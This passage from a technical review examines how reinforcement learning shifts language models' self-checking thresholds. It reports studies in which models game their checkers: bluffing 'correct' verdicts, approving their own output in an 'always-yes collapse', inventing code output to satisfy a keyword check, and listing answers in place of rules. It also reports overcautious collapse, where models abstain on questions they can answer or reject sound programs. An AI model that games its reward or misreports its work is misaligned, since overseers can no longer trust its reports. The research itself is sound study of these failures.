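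Yu and colleagues make the same argument in words, that when more steps are correct, accepting everything does less harm, so an optimistic bias works better. Their measurements support it only in part. GRPO raised planning accuracy on familiar problems for most of the networks. But the 16M network with single labels became worse at planning on hard Sudokus (μ fell from 88.5% to 85.1%) while its e+ rose by 25 points. In the 4M network with detailed labels, μ on the same puzzles rose from 65.2% to 72.0%, and e+ fell. A network's threshold might depend on its average success over all the training problems, which would obscure the relationship within one difficulty level, but a change in μ still can't be the whole explanation.

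The rule also assumes that the consequences of accepting or rejecting a step stay the same while μ changes, which may not hold when the model can retry. Suppose a model may reject one step but must keep the next one it proposes. The replacement will be correct with probability μ, so the model should keep the first step only if the evidence puts its chance of being correct above μ. The evidence does this whenever it falls on the side of the midpoint that indicates a correct step, whether μ is 0.70 or 0.95. Better planning makes the current step more likely to be correct, but it improves the replacement by just as much. A higher μ therefore favours leniency only if a rejection uses up something that a good replacement doesn't restore, such as tokens or part of a shared budget. The effect of a high μ thus depends on limits like those in the previous section.

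Even where the rule applies, learning may not find the best cut-off. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* (Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which people and animals had to adjust to unequal rewards. People typically moved their cut-off too little, whereas animals sometimes moved it too far. Neither result transfers directly to neural networks, but a model trained on rewards could also move its cut-off too far and become more lenient than its training tasks justify.

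### Little credit for checking

Outcome rewards can improve a model's checks only to the extent that those checks change whether the final answer is right. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, examined how often this happens when four reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters solve problems from four maths datasets. They split the solutions at line breaks and had GPT-5 label each piece. Pieces in which a model commented on its own reasoning often made up a third or more of the total. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 40–58% of these comments re-checked an earlier result, and most of the others reconsidered the approach. About 85–95% of the re-checks found no error and changed nothing.

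That figure doesn't measure how many re-checks were needless, because Long and colleagues count a re-check as "confirmatory" if it uncovers no error, even when the model missed one. The share also seems to depend on the problems and the labeling method. In a separate collection of 10,000 re-checks on older competition problems, about 30% corrected something.

Their intervention gives a better idea of what re-checks are worth. A small classifier detected when a model was about to re-check a result, and the system inserted a sentence telling it to move on. Applied to every re-check, on three models and five benchmarks, this shortened solutions by 11–13% and reduced average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. The researchers then skipped a re-check only if more than 80% of the 30 most similar ones in their collection had been unnecessary. Accuracy rose by about half a point in two models and fell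 by 0.9 points in the third, while solutions became 8–9% shorter. (The abstract credits the selective method with savings of up to 20.3%, but that figure comes from skipping every re-check on one benchmark. The selective method saved at most 16.8%.)

An effect of about two points is hard to learn from when the only signal is whether the answer was right. If a model solves 80% of its problems, it takes about 3,200 answers with re-checks and 3,200 without for a two-point difference to be twice its standard error. Large RL runs generate many more answers than that, but the two points combine the effects of every kind of re-check, and training has to separate the kinds that helped from those that didn't.

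The table for d′ = 2 suggests that the problem gets worse as a model improves. Compared with accepting every step, the best check avoids 16 errors per 100 steps at μ = 0.70 but only one at μ = 0.95. At the higher value, checking adds almost no reward, even though the model can tell right steps from wrong ones just as well.

Weak credit alone could make a model's checks either more lenient or stricter. Yu and colleagues suggest that they might become more lenient because trading one kind of error for the other is easy to learn. In their networks, the last layer assigns one score to the tick and another to the cross. Raising the tick's score makes the network accept more steps, whether correct or incorrect, and requires changing only a few parameters. Getting better at distinguishing correct steps from incorrect ones requires computing whether the arithmetic is right, which involves far more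 parameters. The explanation is plausible, and Dong and colleagues' experiments with altered activations also show that a threshold can move with little change in discrimination. But Yu and colleagues didn't test their explanation, for instance by running GRPO on the last layer alone.

The evidence from large models is indirect, because Long and colleagues didn't compare models before and after RL. According to earlier work that they cite, RL makes models reflect on their reasoning more often, which fits poorly with the idea that training discourages rejections and re-checks. If training penalized length, RL should have removed re-checks that almost never change anything. But a model can check its steps often and still judge them leniently.

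### Is a lower threshold a defect?

A lower threshold may not seem like a fault if it earns the most reward on the training tasks. A model that is right 95% of the time would waste effort by checking every step strictly, and in the example above it lets through fewer mistakes than a stricter model that plans less well. On this view, e+ has risen because the model has adapted sensibly to being right more often.

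That defense works only while μ stays high. If μ drops to 0.50 on a new task and the cut-off stays at −0.47, the model accepts 34 wrong steps in every 100 it proposes, instead of three. The cut-off is also optimal only for the reward used in training. A wrong answer there forfeits one reward, whatever consequences the mistake would have elsewhere.

The drift with μ also depends on how the objective counts errors. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues study systems that can accept an answer, reject it or send it to an expensive outside check. Their objective puts a price on the rates of false acceptance and false rejection, so a rare wrong answer weighs more heavily than it would in a simple count. If the outside check is unavailable, their formula implies a cut-off of

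d′/2 + (1/d′) ln(price of e+ / price of e−)

under the same bell-curve assumptions as before. Planning accuracy no longer appears, so a model trained on this objective would have no reason to become more lenient as its steps improved. An outcome reward counts answers instead, and mistakes matter less to it as they become rarer. Its total score may well be higher for that reason, so a designer has to choose between the best average result and a check whose strictness doesn't depend on how often the model is right.

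### Telling the causes apart

No published experiment separates these explanations, but they imply different results. Researchers could test the effect of limited attempts by training copies of one model with different limits and keeping everything else the same. If the limits are responsible, e+ should rise less in copies with looser limits, and it might even fall in those with very loose limits.

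To test the effect of correct steps being common, researchers could keep the limit fixed and adjust the difficulty of the problems so that μ stays near 0.70 throughout training. If the model adapts to its own success, its threshold should then stay steady. If the problems were instead allowed to get easier, the model should become more lenient, and it should become stricter again when they got harder.

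Weak credit affects how well training finds the best threshold but doesn't change where that threshold is. Sampling many more answers per problem would show more clearly which checks help, without changing limits or difficulty. If weak credit causes the leniency, e+ should rise less with larger samples. If leniency earns the most reward, larger samples should lead the model to it more reliably.

All of these tests need a fixed set of steps on which to measure e+, e− and d′. A simpler first experiment would extend the one in which Yu and colleagues replaced a network's labels. Holding e− at 10% and raising e+ in stages would show how inaccurate approvals must become before the network stops using its check, and so how much false acceptance harms training.

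## What happens when the reward pays for an approval that nothing confirms

A program that fails on one input is wrong, but a program that passes every test may still fail on an input that wasn't tested. A reward based on tests can therefore confirm the verdict "buggy" but not "correct". Rewarding "correct" whenever no test has failed also rewards the model for approving every faulty program whose fault the tests miss.

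Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied how reinforcement learning changes a model under such a reward. When approving a program earned slightly more reward than looking for the fault, their code models ended up approving almost every faulty program. When the reward for finding faults was too high, the models rejected about half of the sound programs. The reward acted directly on the models' verdicts because those verdicts were their answers, whereas Yu and colleagues never rewarded their networks for accurate labels. The models also judged programs and puzzles that the researchers supplied, not their own steps.

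### A certain payment against an uncertain one

In the coding task, the model reads a specification and a Python function. If it answers CORRECT, it receives a reward of b, whether or not the function works. If it answers BUGGY, it must add a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. The external checker runs the function and a reference solution on that input. The model receives r if only the reference works or the results differ, and nothing otherwise.

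On a faulty function, CORRECT always earns b. Bottman and Oblomkov call this answer a bluff. An attempt at a counterexample succeeds with probability p, so it earns pr on average. The attempt pays better when

pr/b > 1

and the paper's baseline prediction is that a model goes on reporting bugs under this condition and stops otherwise.

Suppose b = 0.30 and r = 0.388. In a group of eight answers about one faulty function, four say CORRECT and four say BUGGY, and three of the four counterexamples work. The average reward is 0.2955. Bottman and Oblomkov's version of GRPO subtracts this average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so each CORRECT answer gets an advantage of +0.0045, each working counterexample +0.0925 and the failed one −0.2955. The update reinforces the working counterexamples most, but the advantages of the four BUGGY answers add up to −0.018, so the model's verdict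 shifts toward CORRECT. With r = 0.51, the sum would be +0.165 and the verdict would shift toward BUGGY.

Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would move the threshold. For one of their models, Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that the threshold would drop to r = b, or pr/b = 0.77, but they didn't train a model that way to test this.

### Runs on both sides of the threshold

Most of the experiments use a logic task instead of code, because the researchers can generate unlimited examples and check both verdicts exactly. Each problem lists facts and rules in a simple logic language called Datalog and asks whether a given goal follows from them. DERIVABLE corresponds to CORRECT and earns 1 with a valid proof or b = 0.6 without one. UNDERIVABLE earns r if the model backs it with a valid list of everything that does follow. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on solved examples,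 then ran RL on problems with proofs two or three levels deep. Some runs began with a phase they call sharpening, which rewarded only valid proofs and valid lists and so raised p.

The coding task used small Python problems from the MBPP collection. Half of the functions were faulty and had one planted bug each. The two models trained on this task were Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Phi-3.5-mini.

A third setting tests abstention on grade-school maths with Qwen2.5-1.5B. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −λ. Adding λ to every reward keeps the differences between them and gives the same structure as before, with a guaranteed λ for abstaining, 1 + λ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here the guaranteed reward goes to the cautious response, so a collapse means that the model says "I don't know" to questions it can answer.

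Bottman and Oblomkov measure the share of faulty programs that the model reports as BUGGY, and the corresponding shares for the other tasks. They count a run as collapsed if the final share is at most 20% and as surviving if it is at least 60%. The table shows the ratios closest to the threshold at which every run collapsed, and those closest to it at which every run survived.

| Task and starting model | p before RL | All runs collapsed at pr/b = | All runs survived at pr/b = |
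|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, two levels, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, three levels, sharpened | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Abstention, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse. The collapses at the lower ends look permanent, with at most 3% of the better verdicts left. Yet a probe fitted before RL could still separate the two kinds of two-level Datalog problem. In the abstention runs at 0.78, the model declined at least 99% of the test problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

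The evidence is weaker for code because each ratio was run only once and the threshold could lie anywhere between 0.95 and 2.00. The coding reward also skips the tests when the model calls a function CORRECT, so a bluff earns as much as if the tests had missed the bug. Real tests catch many bugs. If they caught half, and the model couldn't tell which half, a bluff would earn only b/2 on average, and a smaller r might be enough.

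### Recovery below the threshold

Some runs survived at ratios slightly below 1, because p can rise during training. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control called the lottery. It gives a reward of r for an UNDERIVABLE verdict at random, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before RL, regardless of whether the list is valid. The average reward is the same at the start, but a model gets no extra reward for improving.

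On the two-level problems at pr/b = 0.95, all four runs with the real checker first fell to lows between 6% and 48%, then climbed back to between 68% and 85% by step 160. All four lottery runs ended at 1% or less. In the runs that recovered, the success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted pr/b above 1. Better lists explain most of the 12-point gain in validity during training, and attempting only easy problems explains about one point.

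Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race. While the ratio is below 1, each update makes attempts rarer, but training on the remaining attempts makes the model succeed more often when it tries. The model recovers if the ratio passes 1 while attempts are still common, but if the attempts run out first, GRPO has none left to reinforce.

The margin is narrow. At 0.93 one of two runs survived, and at 0.80 none did. Across all nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five runs with the real checker survived and none with the lottery did. Before running the three-level problems at 0.92, the researchers used a simulation to predict that each run with the real checker had a 4–13% chance of surviving. None of the three survived, but they still ended at 20–47%, compared with 0.2% or less for the lottery.

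### The pull of sound programs

Runs slightly above the threshold also get worse at first, then improve. At pr/b = 1.25, the share of bugs that the Qwen coder reported fell from 66% to 26% within ten steps and to zero by step 30, then rose to 39% by step 100. Phi's share fell from 65% to 7%, then rose to 49% by step 200.

The sound programs in the training set cause this dip. On a sound program, the reward is b for answering CORRECT and zero for answering BUGGY, so training makes CORRECT more likely. Because the same weights produce the verdict on faulty programs, CORRECT becomes more likely there too. Bottman and Oblomkov write κ for the strength of this effect.

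Let h be the probability that the model answers BUGGY on a given program. To a first approximation, the program's group pushes the verdict toward BUGGY in proportion to h(1 − h) multiplied by how much higher the average reward is for BUGGY than for CORRECT. The factor h(1 − h) is largest when h is 1/2 and zero when the model always gives the same verdict.

Let W_t be the sum of these factors over the faulty programs and W_o their sum over the sound ones. Let p̃ be the success rate on faulty programs, weighted by the same factors. The total push on the verdict for a faulty program is then proportional to

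W_t(p̃r − b) − sW_o b

where s compares how strongly updates on sound and on faulty programs move that verdict. A value of 0 means that the model learns the two kinds separately, and a value of 1 means that an update on either has the same effect. Dividing by W_t b shows that the push favours BUGGY when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = sW_o/W_t

For the Qwen coder before RL, W_o/W_t was 1.04 and s was 0.89, so κ was about 0.9. With p̃ = 0.67, r = 0.51 and b = 0.30, the left side is 1.14 and the right side is about 1.9. Training should therefore make the model answer CORRECT more often at first. But as the model comes to answer CORRECT for nearly all sound programs, W_o shrinks and κ falls toward zero. The right side then falls below the left side as it approaches 1, so the model should start reporting bugs again, which it did.

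The researchers tested this explanation by training the coder only on faulty programs, which removes κ. Its rate of reporting bugs did not dip, and it reported 92% of them at step 10. By step 30, it also called every sound program buggy. Training on sound programs pulls the model toward bluffing, but it also keeps the model from raising false alarms.

The two-level Datalog runs at 1.07 and 1.25 show a smaller dip, from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recover. In these runs, κ has an extra factor because the right answer on a derivable problem earns about 1 rather than just b. The formula averages the effects of individual examples on each other and gives only the direction of a step. Even after allowing for the optimizer's momentum, its predicted turning points for these runs were four to eight steps too early.

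### Paying too much for rejections

Raising r makes a model report more bugs, but the push toward BUGGY also spills over to sound programs. There it competes with the reward for CORRECT. If s′ is the strength of the spillover in this direction, the model starts to reject sound programs when

p̃r/b > 1 + W_o/(s′W_t)

For both code models, this ceiling is a pr/b of about 2.15–2.2. Avoiding the early dip requires a ratio of about 2.1, so there is almost no room between the two.

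In the next table, e+ is the share of faulty programs that the model failed to report, and e− is the share of sound programs that it didn't call correct. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the paper's percentages using the formulas for discrimination and threshold, and don't appear in the paper itself. For each model, every row after the first shows the results at the end of one run.

| Model | pr/b | e+ | e− | d′ | c |
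|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen coder | before RL | 34% | 20% | 1.25 | −0.21 |
| Qwen coder | 0.95 | 100% | 0% | – | – |
| Qwen coder | 1.25 | 61% | 3% | 1.60 | −1.08 |
| Qwen coder | 2.00 | 26% | 21% | 1.45 | −0.08 |
| Qwen coder | 3.00 | 7% | 55% | 1.35 | +0.80 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | before RL | 35% | 26% | 1.03 | −0.13 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.95 | 97% | 0% | – | – |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.25 | 51% | 6% | 1.53 | −0.79 |
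| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.60 | 42% | 14% | 1.28 | −0.44 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2.00 | 34% | 22% | 1.18 | −0.18 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.00 | 13% | 48% | 1.18 | +0.54 |

At pr/b = 3, the Qwen coder called 45% of sound programs correct, down from 80% before RL, and Phi called 52% correct, down from 74%. Both rates had been even lower earlier in training, at 13% and 30%. On an even mix of sound and faulty programs, the Qwen coder would get 69% right after this training, compared with 73% before it and about 76% after training at pr/b = 2. Too high a reward for finding bugs thus made the model less accurate overall, although it missed very few bugs.

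RL can therefore make a check too strict as well as too loose, depending on what is rewarded. In this experiment, RL mostly changed the threshold. Between the ratios of 1.25 and 3, the Qwen coder's c moves by almost two units, while d′ stays at or above its starting value in every row where it can be calculated. Small differences in d′ mean little, because each row is a single run and the calculation makes the usual assumption of bell curves, but c moves a lot in both models.

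Over-rejection was slight in Datalog. On the two-level problems, the model still recognized 98% of derivable goals at a ratio of 3. A right answer on those goals earns a reward greater than b, which strengthens the incentive to answer DERIVABLE and puts the estimated ceiling near 4.

Models have become too strict in other training too. Bottman and Oblomkov cite an experiment in which RL was meant to stop a model from agreeing with false mathematical claims. Afterwards the model called 51.5% of true statements false, up from 38.5%. The mix of training examples can also push a model towards strictness. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes training a model to judge code on a set of programs, 85% of which are faulty. If the reward covers only the verdict, the model can get most of it by rejecting programs without testing them. In a trial run the reward rose, but accuracy on other programs stayed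 at 56–58%. The final design gives little reward for a correct rejection unless the model also supplies an input that makes the program fail.

### Generous, then cut

A designer might want a ratio that is too low for the starting model, for instance to avoid false alarms. The designer could start training at a higher ratio, with the real checker, so that the success rate rises and κ falls. The designer would then cut the ratio once the improved model's success rate is above the threshold for the lower ratio.

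Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on two-level Datalog. They trained a model for 100 steps at pr/b = 3, then cut the ratio to 0.95, with both ratios calculated from the original success rate, p = 0.77. The success rate had risen to 0.87 by the time of the cut, so the effective ratio after it was 1.06. Throughout the next 100 steps, the model gave the right verdict on 89–99% of underivable problems, avoiding the large drop in accuracy seen in the four runs that had trained at 0.95 from the start.

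When the generous phase used the lottery, the success rate stayed at 0.76 and the effective ratio after the cut was 0.93. That model dropped to 29% before recovering to 83%, so a generous reward alone was not enough to avoid the dip.

On three-level problems, sharpening served as the generous phase and raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. The researchers then set r to 1.39 times b, which gave a ratio of 0.92 for the original model and 1.07 for the sharpened one. In three runs, the sharpened model never fell below 67% and ended at 78–82%, while the original model dropped to 4–15% before recovering to 20–47%.

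The schedule may be harder to use on code, where the researchers didn't test it. At a ratio of 3, the generous one in the two-level experiment, both code models rejected about half of the sound programs. Sharpening can't be used in the same form either, because it rewards only verdicts that come with proof, and no test can prove a verdict of CORRECT.

### External checkers that pass wrong answers

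Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately reward unconfirmed approvals. An external checker can also reward wrong work by mistake, and several studies have examined what happens then. These studies measure what the model produces, not how it judges its own steps, so they are only indirect evidence about the internal verifier. When a wrong answer earns a reward, GRPO also reinforces any approvals the model gave on the way to it, whereas a model that had caught the mistake might have earned nothing. This could plausibly make the internal verifier more lenient, but none of these studies tested that.

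Random mistakes by the external checker seem fairly harmless. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier theory that learning still works as long as the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Yu and colleagues' theorem about a model's own check has the same condition. Egashira and colleagues studied systematic mistakes, which a model can learn to exploit. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers and built specific faults into the checker.

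When the checker rejected correct answers, it mostly slowed training, even in an extreme case where it rejected everything written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector with repeated English words. Accepting wrong answers did more lasting damage. When the checker accepted sums that were only close to correct, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, and the models stopped improving before they became as accurate as those trained with a perfect checker.

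The worst results came from a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The models began to write code and make up its output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. Rewarding the word "Certainly" only held back progress, because the models could add it to valid working. The overall error rate didn't predict these differences. Egashira and colleagues cut the range of accepted wrong sums in half, so that only errors on one side of the right answer passed. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the outcome was worse, probably because it pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

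Using a perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to rescue most of the stalled runs, but preventing collapse for "python" required using it on one step in two.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a comparable weakness in logic puzzles. The model sees a set of trains and must state a rule for which ones go east, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A checker that only tests whether the answer labels the given trains correctly will also accept a list of the eastbound ones. To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and checked each answer again, since renaming breaks a list but not a real rule.

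GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which had gone through RLVR, produced such lists, sometimes disguised as rules. GPT-4 models and Ministral, which Helff and colleagues classify as trained without RLVR, never did. GPT-5-mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 458 of the 498 lists came from the harder half of the puzzles. These model families differ in many ways besides RLVR, so the comparison alone can't establish the cause. Better evidence comes from two copies of one base model that the researchers trained with different checkers. The copy with the lax checker increasingly gave answers that failed the renaming test, while the copy whose checker included that test did not.

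Some of these problems may be detectable before training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control policy allows or blocks a request. One reward checked whether the cited reasons were enough to settle the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. That reward reached 0.94 while the exact score fell from 0.73 to 0.67, as the model cited more reasons. Training on the exact score instead raised that score to 0.87.

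The researchers had measured beforehand how often each reward favors the worse of two explanations and whether it tends to score too high. These measurements and a short pilot run predicted the type of failure but not its size. A reward for the decision alone favored the worse explanation about half the time. The model also stopped learning from it almost at once, because nearly every answer contained the right decision and 137 of 150 training steps gave no signal.

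During training, you can't tell from the reward how many of the accepted answers are wrong. Suppose the share of answers that an external checker accepts rises from 60% to 80%, while the share of those that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%. The reward has gone up by a third, but correct answers have dropped from 54% to 48% of the total. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses when this happens with a checker that never rejects a correct answer. Accepted wrong answers contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so an increase in their share can lead to further increases. Updates that favour correct answers over rejected ones can also make accepted wrong answers more likely, if these have enough in common with the correct ones.

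Moya and colleagues also prove that monitoring the training records cannot reveal whether some accepted answers were wrong, because the records would look the same either way. They propose using another method to check whether some of the accepted answers are correct, then adjusting the updates based on the results. In an experiment with a language model, the reward had been rising while correctness fell, and this adjustment reversed the trend.

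## Solving and checking with the same weights

Some training methods use the model's own scores instead of an external checker, so the same weights produce both the answer and the reward. In ordinary RLVR, the same weights also produce answers and judge them, but those judgments don't determine the reward.

An update that changes how a model solves problems also changes some of its other behavior. Checks written inside a solution get the same advantage as the rest of its text. Ordinary RLVR doesn't train the verdict a model gives when a user asks in a separate prompt whether an answer is right, but that verdict can still shift because the model's weights have changed.

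Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives response y, and R(y) the reward for it. The average reward is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all responses, and a small change in the weights alters it by

Σ R(y) × change in π(y) + Σ π(y) × change in R(y)

The first sum is positive when the model shifts toward responses that score well. The second is positive when the responses it already gives start to score better. With an external checker, R(y) doesn't depend on the weights, so the second sum is zero. When the reward is the model's own verdict, the model can also increase its reward by approving responses more often.

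### When the model's verdict is the reward

In *Soft-SVeRL*, researchers at the AI company Cohere trained a small model, Command R7B, to follow instructions such as a word limit or a ban on a certain word. DeepSeek-R1 had turned each training prompt into a checklist of yes/no questions. Command R7B wrote a response, answered the questions about its own response and received a reward that depended on the share of "yes" answers. A program can check these instructions exactly, but the researchers used one only for testing.

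The model initially scored 73.9% on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 such prompts. By step 400 its score had fallen to 55.1%, although the reward it gave itself had gone up. The researchers call this "always-yes collapse", in which the model says yes to almost every question, so bad responses earn as much as good ones. The main text gives no false acceptance rate for this run, so the leniency is an inference from the rising reward and falling accuracy.

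The formula for the acceptance rate shows the incentive when applied to requirements instead of steps. Suppose the responses meet 70% of the requirements, and the model wrongly rejects 10% of the met requirements (e− = 0.10) and wrongly accepts 30% of the unmet ones (e+ = 0.30). Its reward is then 0.72. If it learned to meet every requirement, its reward would rise to 0.90. If it instead accepted every requirement as met, its reward would rise to 1.00 with no improvement in its responses.

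*Soft-SVeRL* gives two causes for the collapse. One is that the model brings the same biases to both roles. The responses it finds easiest to write may also be the ones it overrates, so its verdicts can be accurate on a standard test set and still be too generous on its own output. The other is the incentive to approve, which the researchers call "gradient coupling". (GRPO normally treats rewards as fixed numbers and computes only the first of the two sums. The second comes into play when training also updates the verdicts, and the collapsed run optimized both roles jointly.)

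In another run, the original model served as a fixed judge, and accuracy after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost exactly where it had started. That judge had the same biases but couldn't become more lenient. This suggests that the biases kept the model from improving and that the changing judge caused the decline, although the two runs differ in length. With a stronger outside judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy rose to 84.0% in 200 steps.

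To prevent the collapse, the researchers had the model vote several times on each question and added two terms to the training objective. One trains the verdicts directly, using examples with known labels and the model's own recent responses, labeled by the votes. With eight votes, a requirement counts as met if it gets six or more yeses and as not met if it gets three or fewer. Training skips cases with four or five yeses.

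The other term penalizes yes votes. When a response has failed at least one item on its checklist, the penalty applies to every item that received a yes. It therefore also discourages correct approvals, since a response can fail one requirement and meet the others. Reducing the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 improved the result from 74.8% to 75.6%. Adding the model's own recent responses brought it to 76.3%, and increasing the number of votes from three to eight brought it to 77.0%.

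These runs lasted 100 steps, a quarter as long as the one that collapsed, so it is unclear whether the remedy would hold over longer training. The gains are also small, and the standard error of a score is nearly two points if each of the 541 prompts counts once. The researchers tested the self-judging models only on IFEval, which uses the same types of instruction as the training prompts.

### What remains in ordinary RLVR

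In ordinary RLVR, the external checker doesn't reward a model for approving its own work. The collapse therefore doesn't show that ordinary RLVR makes a model's checks looser, and it can't explain why Yu and colleagues' networks became more lenient.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, trained a model on its own feedback but used an external checker to set the reward. They took a Qwen3-8B model that ordinary RLVR could no longer improve and had it criticize and revise its solutions to hard maths problems, rewarding it only if the final answer was correct. Its accuracy on first attempts rose from 23.7% to 29.8%. A model can therefore learn from its own feedback without collapsing, at least when something else sets the reward. The accuracy figures don't show whether the feedback became more lenient.

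The shared biases remain in ordinary RLVR, and training could make them worse. According to *S²R* (2025), existing models tend to verify an answer by re-solving the problem and comparing the results. This check fails when the model makes the same mistake twice. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 10% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and otherwise gives wrong answers that never recur. Re-solving then accepts 10% of its wrong answers. If training makes the model give that particular wrong answer 90% of the time, re-solving accepts 90% of its wrong answers. The model is right as often as before and compares answers just as strictly, but e+ has risen ninefold. On problems the model has learned to solve reliably, the same consistency makes false rejections rarer.

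*When Does Verification Pay Off?* compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 on nine benchmarks, and its results fit this explanation. Post-training raised false acceptance and lowered false rejection when the models judged their own answers, but it made their verdicts more useful for picking out correct answers from other model families. Across 12 post-trained models, judges also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the ones they were judging.

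Among results from full-size language models, this is the closest to Yu and colleagues', but it doesn't isolate the effect of RL. Both Qwen families went through GRPO along with other post-training, and the answers they judged also changed. The post-trained Qwen3 models re-check their work unprompted in 96% of their solutions, so many of the remaining mistakes may be ones they have already missed once. That can't explain the result for Qwen2.5, which re-checks unprompted in only 1–2% of its solutions and still accepted more of its own wrong answers after post-training.

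### What practice at solving does to verdicts

Liu and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of RL because they trained base models directly on solving problems. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on problems from the MATH dataset, using PPO instead of GRPO. Each model then scored its own solutions. The researchers also trained another set of models on both solving and scoring, rewarding correct scores as well as correct answers. The table shows the results for the largest model, in percent.

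| Benchmark | Before RL: answers right | Before RL: verdicts right | Solving only: answers right | Solving only: verdicts right | Both tasks: answers right | Both tasks: verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 38.3 | 58.4 | 74.5 | 75.9 | 74.8 | 83.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 21.9 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 56.5 | 55.9 | 72.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 13.2 | 48.4 | 36.7 | 41.6 | 36.7 | 65.9 |
| Minerva | 11.9 | 48.4 | 34.2 | 37.3 | 34.6 | 48.6 |
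| AIME 2024 | 2.1 | 45.9 | 12.1 | 21.7 | 12.5 | 75.0 |

On MATH, practice at solving seems to have raised the accuracy of the model's verdicts from 58.4% to 75.9%. But a model that approved every solution would have scored 74.5%, because 74.5% of the solutions were correct. Compared with approving everything, checking avoided only 1.4 errors per 100 solutions on MATH and fewer than ten per 100 on each of the other benchmarks.

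Liu and colleagues don't report e+, but their figures put limits on it. Let A be the share of verdicts that are right and μ the share of solutions that are right. Every wrong verdict is either a false acceptance or a false rejection, so

1 − A = (1 − μ)e+ + μe−

Since e− lies between 0 and 1, e+ lies between (1 − A − μ)/(1 − μ) and (1 − A)/(1 − μ). The range is narrow when few solutions are right, as on the AIME 2024 competition problems. The next table gives this range for all three model sizes, assuming the judged solutions were right as often as those in the solving test.

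| Model | e+ on AIME before RL | Solving only | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 78% | 95–97% | 12–15% |
| 3B | 86–88% | 86–93% | 6–15% |
| 7B | 53–55% | 75–89% | 14–29% |

After training only on solving, the models failed to catch at least three quarters of their own wrong answers. The 7B model's miss rate rose by at least 20 percentage points on problems harder than those it trained on. The 1.5B model also got worse, while the 3B model showed no clear change.

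The increase in e+ is less certain because of how the verdicts were scored. The models had to give one score to a wrong answer and another to a response without a final answer in the required format. Mixing up the two counts as an error, as does an unreadable verdict, so the true e+ may be lower. The base models probably left out the formatted answer more often, which is easy to spot. If so, RL removed some of the easy cases, and e+ could have risen without any change in how the models judged the mathematics. AIME is also a small test, with 30 problems.

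Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 instruct models with GRPO on DAPO-Math-17K, a collection of maths problems. To control for changes in the solutions, they had the models judge a fixed set of solutions written by a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 1.5B, 3B and 7B models, in that order. Solving accuracy is the average over six maths benchmarks.

| Training | Verdicts right | Answers right |
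|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 45.6 / 59.8 / 64.5 | – |
| Solving only | 46.0 / 55.2 / 68.8 | 20.2 / 28.5 / 38.9 |
| Checking only | 62.3 / 65.7 / 69.5 | 21.7 / 29.5 / 38.4 |
| Both in each step | – | 21.1 / 28.5 / 37.2 |
| Checking first, then solving | – | 21.6 / 29.1 / 38.7 |
| Alternating | – | 22.7 / 29.4 / 40.3 |

Training on solving problems left the smallest model's verdicts about as accurate as before, made the 3B model's less accurate and made the 7B model's more accurate. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the models became more or less likely to accept wrong answers. In another test, GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, and the models had to continue those solutions. The model trained on solving recovered slightly more often than before training, so there is no sign that it became worse at catching errors partway through a solution.

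Wu and Raghunathan also found that when their RLVR-trained model revised its solutions, it ended up slightly more accurate with itself as the judge than with the original Qwen3-8B. The evidence from larger models therefore agrees that practice at solving does little to improve checking. It is much less clear that such practice raises false acceptance, because the signs of a rise come from models judging their own solutions, where changes in the solutions can be mistaken for changes in the judging.

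### Rewarding correct verdicts

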